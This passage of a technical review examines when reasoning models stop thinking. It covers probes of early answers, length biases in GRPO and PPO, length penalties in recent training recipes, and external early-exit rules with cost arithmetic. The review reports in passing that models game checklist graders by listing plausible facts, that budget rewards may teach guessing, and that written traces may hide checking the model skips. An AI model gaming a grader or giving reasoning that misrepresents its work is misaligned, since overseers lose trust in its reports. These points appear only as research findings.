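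"Planning" may be too strong a word for this. Harder MATH problems take longer, so if a model registers difficulty, its activations will predict length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work showing that models distinguish hard problems from easy ones in their early layers. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) also attributes predictable length to difficulty, in models that handle images as well as text.

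*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found little sign that models plan the length of a solution in advance. Early activations predicted the length poorly on most tasks. They predicted it well only when longer questions needed longer solutions, so the model could simply have been responding to the length of the question. Prediction failed when the length depended on the path between two points in a network, which the model had to work out.

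The starting state also can't explain why traces for the same question differ, because they all begin from the same activations. It probably sets how inclined the model is to stop, while the trace determines when the model writes an answer that triggers the marker. If so, a model that mistakes an easy question for a hard one would start out too inclined to continue.

### From small models to frontier models

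The LessWrong author found the same kind of late-layer check in Qwen3-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small on MATH-500. Huang and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues tested none above 32 billion, using mostly Qwen models. Internal behavior can change a lot with size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that larger Qwen3 models were better at planning for a later word, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Koh and colleagues found that inserting a marker failed to end the reasoning in about 2% of cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in 23% to 34% with QwQ-32B. Two 14-billion-parameter models also differed widely, so training matters as well as size.

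Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from large models in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes to predict the model's final multiple-choice answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict it almost from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes began near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned.

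On MMLU, the probe could read the final answer earlier in larger models. Needless thinking on easy questions may therefore be at least as common in frontier models, since they can recall more answers immediately. But an early answer isn't always right. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that applied to an older version of the language, before the model corrected itself at step 38. Stopping when the probe was confident would have given the user the wrong answer.

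Boppana and colleagues did not test what triggers the end-of-thinking marker, so it is unclear whether a frontier model checks a stated answer as Qwen3-1.7B seems to. Outsiders can't run the insertion test on closed models because they can't alter the traces or activations. Anyone with a large downloadable model could repeat it, since it requires only editing the trace and reading the marker's probability. Extending the test beyond mathematics is harder because a draft letter or a software migration has no single number for the model to state and check, so some other signal must end the thinking in those tasks.

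## Tracing the stopping point back to training

When a model stops thinking depends on which training attempts earned reward and how the training algorithm distributed that reward across their tokens. Developers control some of this deliberately, for example by penalizing each token. But one widely used algorithm accidentally favored long wrong answers because of how it averaged over tokens.

### When tokens are free

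The reward DeepSeek used for R1-Zero did not penalize length, so it favored longer traces whenever they improved accuracy, even slightly. On easy questions, though, such a reward may not affect length at all. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compared 16 attempts at each question and reinforced the better ones. If all 16 were right, none was better than the rest and training changed nothing, so it did not favor adding 2 and 3 in 39 tokens over doing it in 901. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training signal fell to zero on easy problems once the model got everything right. A model's habits on easy questions therefore probably come from training on harder ones.

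Some training set-ups do penalize length, though unintentionally. Developers often penalize a model for drifting from its starting version, and this penalty adds up token by token. *ARES* (2025) shows mathematically that limiting the drift also limits how much the average amount of thinking can grow. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes adding a bonus for longer responses to offset the penalty. The model consistently learned to write long, detailed reasoning with the bonus, but did so only in some settings without it.

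### How GRPO favored long wrong answers

GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the others at the same question:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R_i is the reward for attempt i. The algorithm then averages over the tokens in each attempt. Leaving out a rule that limits large changes, this means that

push on each token in attempt i = A_i / (number of tokens in attempt i)

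A positive push raises the token's future probability, and a negative one lowers it. If eight of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1.

| Attempt | Push on each token |
|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | +0.0001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −0.0001 |

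Each token in the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that GRPO favors short responses among right answers and long ones among wrong answers.

Fatemi and colleagues object that the longer response also has ten times as many tokens, so the total penalty is the same. That is true, but the end-of-thinking marker appears only once in each trace. A marker that closes a wrong trace after 1,000 tokens gets ten times the penalty of one after 10,000, so training discourages early wrong stops more than late ones.

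Fatemi and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on the division by length. When an answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of the end marker at the point where the model stopped, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. When the answer is right, the opposite happens. This alone doesn't prove that wrong answers make responses longer, because training also discourages every other token in a wrong answer, including each "wait". The missing step may be that the end marker is very improbable at most points in a trace. Discouraging an ordinary token at those points mainly raises the probability of other ordinary tokens, so the trace continues either way. Discouraging the end marker where the model stopped makes the model more likely to continue. If so, wrong answers would lengthen traces even without the division by length.

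Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as the reward rose in both cases, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and its wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy overall.

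So the averaging accounted for some of the growth in length, but not all. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same bias contributed to R1-Zero's ever longer responses, though they didn't retrain R1-Zero to check. They also found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its responses with them weren't necessarily more accurate.

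*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence that training on wrong answers lengthens responses. With a simpler fine-tuning method, a model trained on both right and wrong attempts wrote longer responses than one trained only on right attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets. If eight of 16 attempts are right, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is right, or 15 are, it is 0.24, so the question gets roughly twice the weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in this kind of training, calls this a difficulty bias. The bias affects stopping indirectly, by giving more influence to the lengths that happen to work on very easy and very hard questions.

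### The same flaw in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older algorithm that judges each token separately. A second network predicts the final reward at every point in the response. When the actual reward differs from the last prediction, the earlier tokens share the credit or blame, which fades with distance:

credit for the token k places before the end = fᵏ · R

Here R is the final reward minus the last prediction, and the fading factor f is usually 0.95. A token 100 places before the end receives only about 0.6% of R. Over a long response, the credit adds up to about R / (1 − f), or 20R. If the software then averages over all T tokens,

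loss ≈ −R / (T · (1 − f))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. When a wrong answer gets a reward R of −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. When the answer is right, the loss is negative and is lowest for short responses. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

To test this, they trained a small DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer, which they call direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes responses longer. But under the formula, the loss would fall whatever had lengthened the responses. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because no attempt had received a higher reward than any other. An increase in trace length during training therefore doesn't prove that a model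 is learning to reason better.

Both explanations depend partly on the same averaging step, which divides by the length of the response. PPO's published formula doesn't include this division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

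At least one developer of large models has moved away from both divisions. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. It divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch rather than the number in each response. A token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore counts as much as one in a 1,000-token wrong answer.

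The choice of training questions can also shorten traces without any penalty for length. Fatemi and colleagues first train a model on hard problems, then train it again on a small set of problems that it solves at least some of the time. Because more of its attempts in the second round are correct, the training more often favors shorter responses. They report much shorter reasoning with accuracy maintained or improved. They also note that correct responses tend to be shorter, with the small DeepSeek model averaging 3,518 tokens on MATH500 when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. As in other such comparisons, harder problems probably explain much of the gap.

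### Putting a price on tokens

A length penalty makes the cost of thinking explicit. In its simplest form,

reward = c − λ · n

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty for each. If p(n) is the chance of being right after n tokens, the expected reward is p(n) − λ · n. With steadily diminishing returns, it peaks where one more token raises the chance of a right answer by exactly λ. The user's net value peaks at the same point only if

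λ = cost of one token to the user / value of a right answer over a wrong one

The cost includes waiting time. The table applies this to the accuracy figures for the $2 question.

| User | Cost of 1,000 tokens | Right answer is worth | Matching penalty per 1,000 tokens | Best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, and a wrong answer does no damage | $0.196 | $2 | 0.098 | 2,000 tokens |
| Waiting, and a wrong answer does $8 of damage | $0.196 | $10 | 0.0196 | 5,000 tokens |
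| Overnight job, and a wrong answer does no damage | $0.01 | $2 | 0.005 | 6,000 tokens |

The matching penalties differ by a factor of almost 20, so no single value suits all three. If the developer trains the model for the overnight job, the user in the first row loses 51 cents on this question. If the developer trains it for that user, the overnight job loses 24 cents.

The developer also has to decide whether wrong answers should pay the penalty. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), they earn zero whatever their length. With the simplest penalty of this kind, the reward is c · (1 − λ · n), and another token is worthwhile when

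(gain in p) · (1 − λ · n) > λ · p

If the model has almost no chance of being right, the right-hand side is close to zero, so thinking longer carries almost no penalty. Training this way therefore does little to teach the model to end a hopeless trace, even though the user still pays for those tokens.

Charging for wrong answers causes a different problem. When all the attempts at a hard question fail, the shortest failure earns the most, and the model learns to give up sooner. *EFRame* (2025) warns that under GRPO, length takes over completely when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. The division by standard deviation makes this worse. With the simple penalty above, the advantage in such a group becomes

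A_i = (mean of n − n_i) / (standard deviation of n)

When a group's attempts are all right or all wrong, the penalty λ cancels out, so cutting it to a hundredth of its value doesn't weaken the push towards short responses. If the attempts are all right, the user usually wants shorter ones, although the model may skip checks that would have caught an occasional mistake. If they are all wrong, the model may learn to stop early before it has learned to solve the problem. Dr. GRPO keeps λ in the calculation because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

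*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* also penalizes tokens heavily on easy problems and very lightly on hard ones. Yet a token costs the user the same on both, and the formula already allows more thinking wherever it raises the chance of a right answer. A lower penalty on hard problems makes sense for the user only if solving them is worth more than solving easy ones. It makes more sense as a training aid, since it avoids discouraging long attempts that the model hasn't yet learned to complete.

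### How developers trained recent models

Published training recipes for recent models include several methods of influencing how long the models reason. Most of the details below come from Raschka's review of the developers' technical reports.

| Model | Pressure on length during training | Setting for users |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | A token budget that applies only in alternate phases | Thinking on or off |
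| Kimi K3 | A reward of −1 for exceeding the budget | Low, high or max |
| DeepSeek V4 | A different length penalty for each specialist model | No thinking, high or max |
| Inkling | A cost per token that depends on the requested effort | A number from 0 to just under 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Imitation of another model, then length-adjusted rewards | Off, medium or regular |

**Kimi K2.5.** Moonshot found that models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use extra tokens later, even on complex problems. They kept to the cut-down reasoning they had learned. Its solution, called Toggle, switches between two phases after a fixed number of training steps. One phase rewards any right answer, up to the usual maximum length. In the other,

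reward = c, if the response is within budget or the model still often fails the problem
reward = 0, otherwise

The model "often fails" a problem when its share of right answers is below a set threshold. The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's right answers, measured once at the start. If the budget is 6,000 tokens and the model usually solves the problem, a right answer after 6,001 tokens gets no reward, just like a wrong one.

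Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Output fell by 25% to 30% on average with almost no loss of performance, and the traces contained far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also used fewer tokens on GPQA and MMLU-Pro but scored slightly lower. These results cover length and accuracy but don't show whether the model remained well calibrated. Yoon and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing second thoughts can make a model overconfident without changing its accuracy.

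Toggle takes the budget from the model's own correct answers, so a wordy model starts with a large budget and becomes brief only relative to its earlier output. K2.5 still averaged 25,000 tokens on AIME 2025, compared with 30,000 for K2 Thinking and 15,000 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about a point lower than K2.5. On GPQA, K2.5 used 14,000 tokens, slightly more than K2 Thinking's 13,000. Moonshot changed much else between K2 Thinking and K2.5, so comparing them doesn't measure Toggle's effect.

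When Kimi K3 is trained on simple tasks that a program can grade, a right answer within the budget earns +1, a wrong answer within it earns 0, and any response over the budget earns −1. Even a guess with no chance of being right therefore scores higher than a response that runs over.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right if it answers now and an 80% chance if it finishes its calculation, but with a probability q the calculation will take it over the budget. Finishing earns more on average when

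0.8 · (1 − q) − q > 0.5

which means that q must be below about 17%. With K2.5's reward of zero for an overrun, the limit would be 37.5%. K3's reward thus favors stopping further ahead of the limit. The user might well prefer the model to continue. On the $2 question, an extra 500 tokens cost a waiting user about 10 cents, while the improvement from 50% to 80% is worth 60 cents.

A clear advantage of the harsher reward is that the model can learn to finish even from questions it never answers correctly. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question fail, eight with a wrong answer and eight by running over the length limit. If both failures earn zero, comparing the attempts gives the model nothing to learn from. If overruns earn −1 instead, the average is −0.5, so finishing scores above average and becomes more likely. This should reduce endless traces, a common failure in small models. But the model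 can learn to finish by guessing, since "I don't know" presumably earns no more than a wrong answer.

The claim that K3 guesses more often for this reason is inferred from the reward, not measured. Some evidence suggests that it stops early on easy work. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), K3 used a median of 55 reasoning tokens on six coding tasks, compared with 351 and 195 for two K2 models, and it succeeded in every run. When the prompt asked for several approaches, its reasoning grew almost 17-fold, so the short traces didn't reflect a fixed limit. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between K3 and the K2 models came from the budget.

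K3's three effort levels come from nine specialist models. In each of three areas (general tasks, general agents and coding agents), Moonshot trained one specialist with a large budget, then lowered the budget to produce the high- and low-effort versions. It combined all nine into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would give each token. The final model therefore learns when to stop partly by matching the probability the specialists give the end-of-thinking marker.

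**DeepSeek V4.** DeepSeek also trained specialists and merged them by distillation. Each specialist has its own length penalty and limit on total text. The "max" specialist has a lower penalty, a higher limit, and an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Adding that sentence to another model's prompt wouldn't have the same effect, because that model hasn't learned to associate it with longer traces. DeepSeek doesn't report the size of the penalties, so outsiders can't work out which users they suit.

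**Inkling.** Thinking Machines, the American company behind Inkling, put the requested effort in the system message, a set of instructions that comes before the user's text, and changed the cost of each token to match. Raschka thinks the reward probably looked something like

reward = task score − λ(e) · tokens

where e is the effort and λ(e) falls as e rises. This is the closest of these recipes to the user's formula, since people with different costs can ask for different prices. But Thinking Machines hasn't published the function λ(e), so a user can't calculate which effort corresponds to, say, 0.098 per 1,000 tokens. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a guide for developers, sets "low" at 0.3, "medium" at 0.6 and the default, "high", at 0.9. It warns that a higher number doesn't guarantee a longer response or a more accurate one, and that even 0.0 doesn't strictly prevent reasoning.

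Sun and colleagues found that effort in current models, Inkling included, behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a learned tradeoff between tokens and accuracy. If a model had fully learned that tradeoff, a lower penalty per token would hardly lengthen its traces on questions where more thinking can't help. The models seem to have learned to adjust how much they write across all questions, rather than to judge how much each question would benefit from more thinking.

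NVIDIA taught Nemotron 3 Ultra its medium-effort mode with examples that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote at medium effort. It then used that mode for about 2.5% of the prompts in reinforcement learning, with rewards adjusted for length. When Nemotron stops thinking at this setting therefore depends partly on choices OpenAI made for a different model.

### Learning from traces cut short

A length penalty works only if the model sometimes writes a short, successful trace that training can reinforce. If one attempt in 100 stops at a good early point, a group of eight attempts will contain no such attempt 92% of the time, and the penalty can then only favor some long traces over others.

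*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called Just-Enough Thinking, or JET. It cuts some of the model's traces short during training, which gives the algorithm short examples in the model's own style. A length reward then favors concise reasoning and is designed to protect correctness. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, JET reduced output on a set of olympiad problems by 46.3% and raised accuracy by 4.6%. SAGE-RL, described in the previous section, also supplies short examples, but finds them by searching instead of cutting traces short.

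Training on NVIDIA's truncated traces teaches a model to answer after its reasoning is cut off, whereas JET is meant to teach the model to stop by itself once it has reasoned enough.

Han and colleagues argue that reasoning models have enough information early in the trace, so the later steps are redundant. The results show that a small model can learn to write much less without losing accuracy on the tested problems. The results are weaker evidence that the model already had the answer at the points where it used to keep reasoning, because training may also have improved its early reasoning. The headline figures also reflect both the shortened traces and the length reward, so they don't show how much each contributed.

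### What graders reward

No program can mark a letter or a piece of advice as right or wrong, so developers often have another language model grade it. Moonshot's graders for Kimi K2.5 grade responses on qualities such as helpfulness and an appropriate level of detail. Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria so that the model being trained can't score well by exploiting the quirks of one.

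Graders often reward long answers. Thinking Machines used a grader that compares each response with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and found that models could score well by listing plausible facts, because some might match. Suppose an extra fact has a 20% chance of matching an item worth one point and a 40% chance of being false. Adding it gains 0.2 points on average if the grader ignores false statements, but loses 0.2 if the grader deducts a point for each one. Thinking Machines therefore added a second grader, which searches the web to verify each claim and penalizes those that fail the check.

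This is evidence about the length of answers. The effect on reasoning traces is less certain, because a grader that scores only the answer doesn't directly reward a long trace. A model might still learn to think for longer if that helps it find more facts to include in the answer.

Thinking Machines also trained Inkling on short factual questions with a reward that favors answering only when the model is likely to be right, and otherwise favors saying "I don't know" or giving a hedged guess. Unlike K3's budget reward, this encourages the model to stop and admit its uncertainty when its reasoning is unlikely to reach the right answer.

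If a length penalty counts only the tokens in the trace, a model can avoid it by continuing to reason in the answer, as some models already do when software closes their traces early. Kimi K2.5's budget counts the whole response, so moving reasoning into the answer doesn't lower the count. For agents, the count also has to include later requests and text sent to tools.

A budget used in training may also affect users who never asked for one. If overruns scored badly in training, the model might cut its reasoning short whenever a prompt resembles a budgeted training task, even if the user wants a thorough answer. Moonshot's experience with rigid budgets suggests that this behavior can persist when more tokens are available.

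A length penalty acts on the written trace, which may not show everything the model does. When Moonshot reports fewer repeated checks after Toggle, the model may be checking less or writing down less of its checking. Developers can partly test this with the method Carlon and colleagues used for budgets, cutting traces from before and after the training at the same points and comparing the answers. They should also compare confidence at the model's own stopping points, since a missing check may affect confidence before it affects accuracy.

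## Adding a stopping rule from outside the model

Anyone who runs a downloadable model can change when it stops thinking without retraining it, by adding an early exit. Most early exits follow the same loop:

1. **Pick the checkpoints.** The model thinks until it has written a set number of tokens, or a word such as "Wait" that often begins a new round of checking.
2. **Obtain a signal.** For example, the software has the model write a trial answer on a copy of the trace and measures its confidence in that answer.
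3. **Compare the signal with a threshold.** If the signal is too low, the software throws the trial answer away and the model resumes thinking where it left off.
4. **Close the trace.** Otherwise, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model gives its answer.

In one example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109, and the model thought for 1,060 tokens. Its trial answers were 99 at the start and after 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 onwards. Stopping at 512 tokens would have saved about half the thinking, but a rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would have stopped at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99.

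### Three signals compared

**Confidence in a trial answer.** DEER, introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si et al., 2025), prompts the model for a trial answer whenever the model is about to write a word such as "Wait". The decision to stop depends on the model's confidence in that answer, which is calculated by taking the highest token probability at each position in the answer and averaging these values.

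**The model's own judgment.** DTSR, from Xiang and colleagues, also checks at such words, but only if at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. In a separate prompt, it shows the model the question and the trace so far, and asks it to score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. DTSR ends the trace only at a score of 100, because lower thresholds cut accuracy significantly. On one mathematics problem, the model scored its reasoning 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth. On MATH-500, asking for the score inside the trace used 3,254 tokens and reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 2,247 tokens and 95.0% for the separate prompt.

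Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier, LearnStop, on up to 500 questions per task. At each of 14 checkpoints, it predicts whether stopping is safe, meaning that either the trial answer is right or full thinking would end in a wrong answer anyway. It uses eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the confidence of the trial answer, how long that answer has stayed the same and how often the model has written words like "wait". A classifier trained only to predict whether the trial answer is right does not learn to stop when further thinking would not help, and its token savings on mathematics with Qwen3 were 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points lower.

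| Method | Models and tasks | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER, original test | Four DeepSeek distillations, mathematics and science | 30% to 43% | +1.7 to +5.7 points |
| DEER, rerun by Xiang and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models, mathematics and science | 23% to 30% | −2.6 to −1.4 points |
| DTSR | The same Qwen3 models and tasks | 29% to 35% | −0.9 to +0.4 points |
| LearnStop | Two Qwen3 models, mathematics | 25% to 51% | −2.9 to −2.4 points |
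| LearnStop | Four models, MMLU-Pro | 19% to 26% | −2.7 to −1.6 points |

The gains in DEER's original test are probably overstated. Without early exit, the 7-billion-parameter model got 24.8% of the GPQA questions right and the smallest model 5.6%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Guan and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 thinking tokens and measured 51.8% for the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the original test, many responses probably hit a length limit before giving an answer, so DEER could raise accuracy just by making the model answer in time. The 2026 conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* covers 11 models and still reports small accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%.

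DTSR has the best balance in the table, but Xiang and colleagues show how its two settings affect results on MATH-500, which is also one of the test sets. Dong and colleagues allowed LearnStop to lose up to 5% of all questions, which partly explains its losses. Its savings are net of the tokens spent on trial answers.

DEER's rerun added a condition for Qwen3, which tends to be overconfident. The trace ended only if the model also produced the end-of-thinking marker after its trial answer. On MATH-500, the marker alone worked better than confidence alone, as the LessWrong test with inserted answers would suggest.

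A stopping rule can also use the marker without generating a trial answer. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ends the trace when the marker is among the five most likely next tokens, or when it has ranked fairly high for several sentences in a row. The paper reports over 30% fewer tokens on average with about the same accuracy. The check adds almost no computation because the model already calculates these probabilities.

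Early exits are harder to use with closed models, which generally don't reveal token probabilities. *Entropy After ‹/Think›* (2025) instead has a small local model read the trace and measures how uncertain that model is about what would follow the ‹/think› marker. A 4-billion-parameter model could do this for Claude 3.7. But this method still needs the text of the trace, which the large providers now mostly withhold.

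### What the checks cost

Suppose the software asks for a 30-token trial answer after every 256 tokens of thinking. The checks add 30/256, or about 12%, to the number of tokens. If f is the share of the original thinking that remains, the rule saves tokens only when

f · (1 + 30/256) < 1

so f must be below 89.5%. The rule has to remove at least 10.5% of the thinking to break even. If it removes 30%, the net saving is about 22%. If all traces are equally long and every early exit comes halfway through, at least 21% of traces must exit early, because the others pay for the checks and save nothing.

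Checks can use far fewer tokens. Dong and colleagues ended each trial answer at its first line break, so the answers averaged 4 to 11 tokens, and placed the checkpoints further apart later in the trace. Checking at all 14 then added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the token count. When they instead counted every trial answer as the maximum 48 tokens, LearnStop's saving with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K fell from 45.7% to 23.8%, less than a simple cap saved.

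The bill also depends on whether the provider charges for reading the trace again. Each check sends the trace so far as input, and resuming the thinking sends it a second time. For a 2,048-token trace with checks every 256 tokens, this takes 14,336 input tokens. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, they cost as much as 3,584 output tokens, which is more than the whole trace. If a discount for repeated text lowers the price to a fortieth of an output token, they cost as much as about 358. On the user's own machine, the software can usually keep the processed trace in memory and avoid processing it again.

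A stopping rule can reduce the number of tokens and still make users wait longer. In Xiang and colleagues' test on MATH-500, DEER cut the length by 42% but raised the time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, while DTSR lowered the time to 1.9 seconds. They attribute the delay to DEER's software, which started each round of checks only when all the questions were ready. Dong and colleagues let each request proceed separately, and response time then fell in line with the number of tokens.

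Koh and colleagues also found that some of the saved thinking reappears in the answer. With DEER on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this happened in about 40% of the MATH-500 cases where the exit removed at least 90% of the thinking, but rarely where it removed less than 20%. It never happened when the model ended the trace itself. On the eight AIME problems where it happened, the model typically wrote another 4,674 tokens before its second marker.

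### Compared with a simple cap

Most studies compare an early exit with full thinking, but capping thinking at the same length for every question also saves tokens, needs no training and requires only one forced answer. Dong and colleagues compared such a cap with LearnStop, an early-exit method, allowing each to lose at most 5% of all questions. A question counts as lost if the model answers it correctly with full thinking but incorrectly when stopped early. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the cap saved an average of 20.5% of tokens and LearnStop saved 22.7%.

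The results behind these averages differ widely. On mathematics with Qwen3, LearnStop saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the cap. On MMLU-Pro, the cap saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more for all four models, though for two of them the difference varied enough between random splits of the questions to change sign. With full thinking, the models get 18% to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. Stopping early can't lower accuracy on those questions, and a cap shortens every long trace among them.

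Rules based on a single signal did worse. Dong and colleagues tested four such signals, including a confidence signal like DEER's, and let the software choose the best one for each task. The chosen signal still saved less than the cap in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high for wrong answers, the 5% limit forces a strict threshold, which few traces reach. The tests used reimplementations on a common set of checkpoints, so they don't rank the original systems. But a saving of 30% compared with full thinking is weak evidence for a stopping rule if a cap might have saved nearly as much.

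A cap also shortens the longest waits the most. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, the slowest tenth of requests took more than 139 seconds with full thinking, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 48 seconds with the cap.

### How good could a stopping rule be?

Guan and colleagues used the data from their truncation probing to calculate the best results that three strategies could have achieved. For each strategy and each average budget of B tokens, they solved

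F(B) = max (1/N) · Σ r_u(a_u), subject to (1/N) · Σ c_u(a_u) ≤ B

Here u is one of the N things the strategy decides about, and a_u is the stopping decision for it. That decision has a recorded accuracy of r_u and uses c_u thinking tokens. Plotting F against B gives the strategy's frontier.

Routing sets each question to either no thinking or full thinking before the model starts. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats this choice as a harder form of early exit, since there is no trace to examine yet. A per-question cap applies one limit to all 16 traces on a question, while an early exit can stop each trace at a different point.

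Suppose a model writes two traces of 8,000 tokens on a question it can't answer without thinking. The first gives the right answer from 2,000 tokens onwards. The second gives it only between 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, then changes to a wrong one. Routing gets at most one of the two right, at an average of 8,000 tokens. A cap of 3,000 tokens gets both right. Stopping the first trace at 2,000 tokens and the second at 3,000 also gets both right, at an average of 2,500.

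Routing a question to no thinking or full thinking is equivalent to setting a cap of zero or a very high cap, and separate exits can reproduce any cap. At the same budget, the best possible exits therefore do at least as well as the best caps, which do at least as well as the best routing. The differences are large when averaged over six models and four benchmarks.

| Strategy | Share of thinking tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
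|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 100% | 72.3% |
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Per-question caps | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exits | **14.2%** | **about 81%** |

No real rule could reach these frontiers, because the calculation uses the recorded outcomes to skip questions the model never gets right and to end each trace where its trial answers turned out best. The ceiling for early exits is the accuracy of full thinking plus the 9-point loss that Guan and colleagues measured, so it includes the same lucky peaks. Reducing that loss to about 7 points, as the earlier correction suggests, lowers the ceiling to about 79%. Luck inflates the other two frontiers less, because each of their decisions covers 16 traces, which gives 256 trial answers per option instead of 16. Part of the advantage of early exits over caps is therefore due to luck.

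Guan and colleagues turned the data into a benchmark, OTBench, and tested one public method of each kind on held-out questions: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for per-question caps, and ThinkBrake for early exit. All three fell below their frontiers, but the researchers chart the gaps without giving figures. In Xiang and colleagues' results, DTSR needed 65% to 71% of the tokens to come within a point of full thinking, compared with 14.2% on the early-exit frontier. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the models and tasks differ.

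That distance doesn't show how much a better rule could gain, because closing part of it would require knowing the future. The adaptation to the benchmark may also have hurt Predictive Scheduling's results, because Guan and colleagues trained it to predict the average length at which individual traces peaked, which isn't the best shared cap. But OTBench leaves out the compute used for checking, so its results overstate the performance of methods whose checks use a lot of compute.

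### Early exits and harmful overthinking

An early exit could also raise accuracy by stopping the model before it abandons a right answer. But when Caldarella and colleagues stopped traces once a trial answer had stayed unchanged for two steps, this reduced wasted thinking but lowered accuracy from 66.5% with full thinking to 63.2%, since wrong answers can stay unchanged too. Waiting for five unchanged steps raised accuracy only to 64.3% and lengthened the average trace from 5.1 steps to 8.9.

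The rule that waits longer also misses any right answer that the model keeps for fewer than five steps before changing it. Training a model to think less had a similarly limited effect. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to choose whether to reason, wrote traces half as long as those of VL-Rethinker, which was trained to think more. It still changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

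### When to add a rule, and where to set its threshold

The same early exit can help one user and hurt another. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop saved about 1,090 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The table applies the prices from the $2 question.

| User | Value of saved tokens | Cost of lost accuracy | Net effect per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, and a wrong answer does no damage | 21 cents | 5 cents | +16 cents |
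| Waiting, and a wrong answer does $8 of damage | 21 cents | 25 cents | −4 cents |
| Overnight job, and a wrong answer does no damage | 1 cent | 5 cents | −4 cents |

An external rule is therefore most likely to be worth adding when someone is waiting for the answer, traces are long, errors do little harm and the operator controls the software that runs the model. It gains little if the model already stops early. Two small DeepSeek models averaged under 200 thinking tokens on GSM8K, and LearnStop saved 8% on one and nothing on the other. A user who can easily check answers might do better with laddering, which tries low effort first and repeats at high effort only if the check fails.

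The threshold should follow from the cost of an error:

largest acceptable loss of accuracy = value of the tokens saved / value of a right answer over a wrong one

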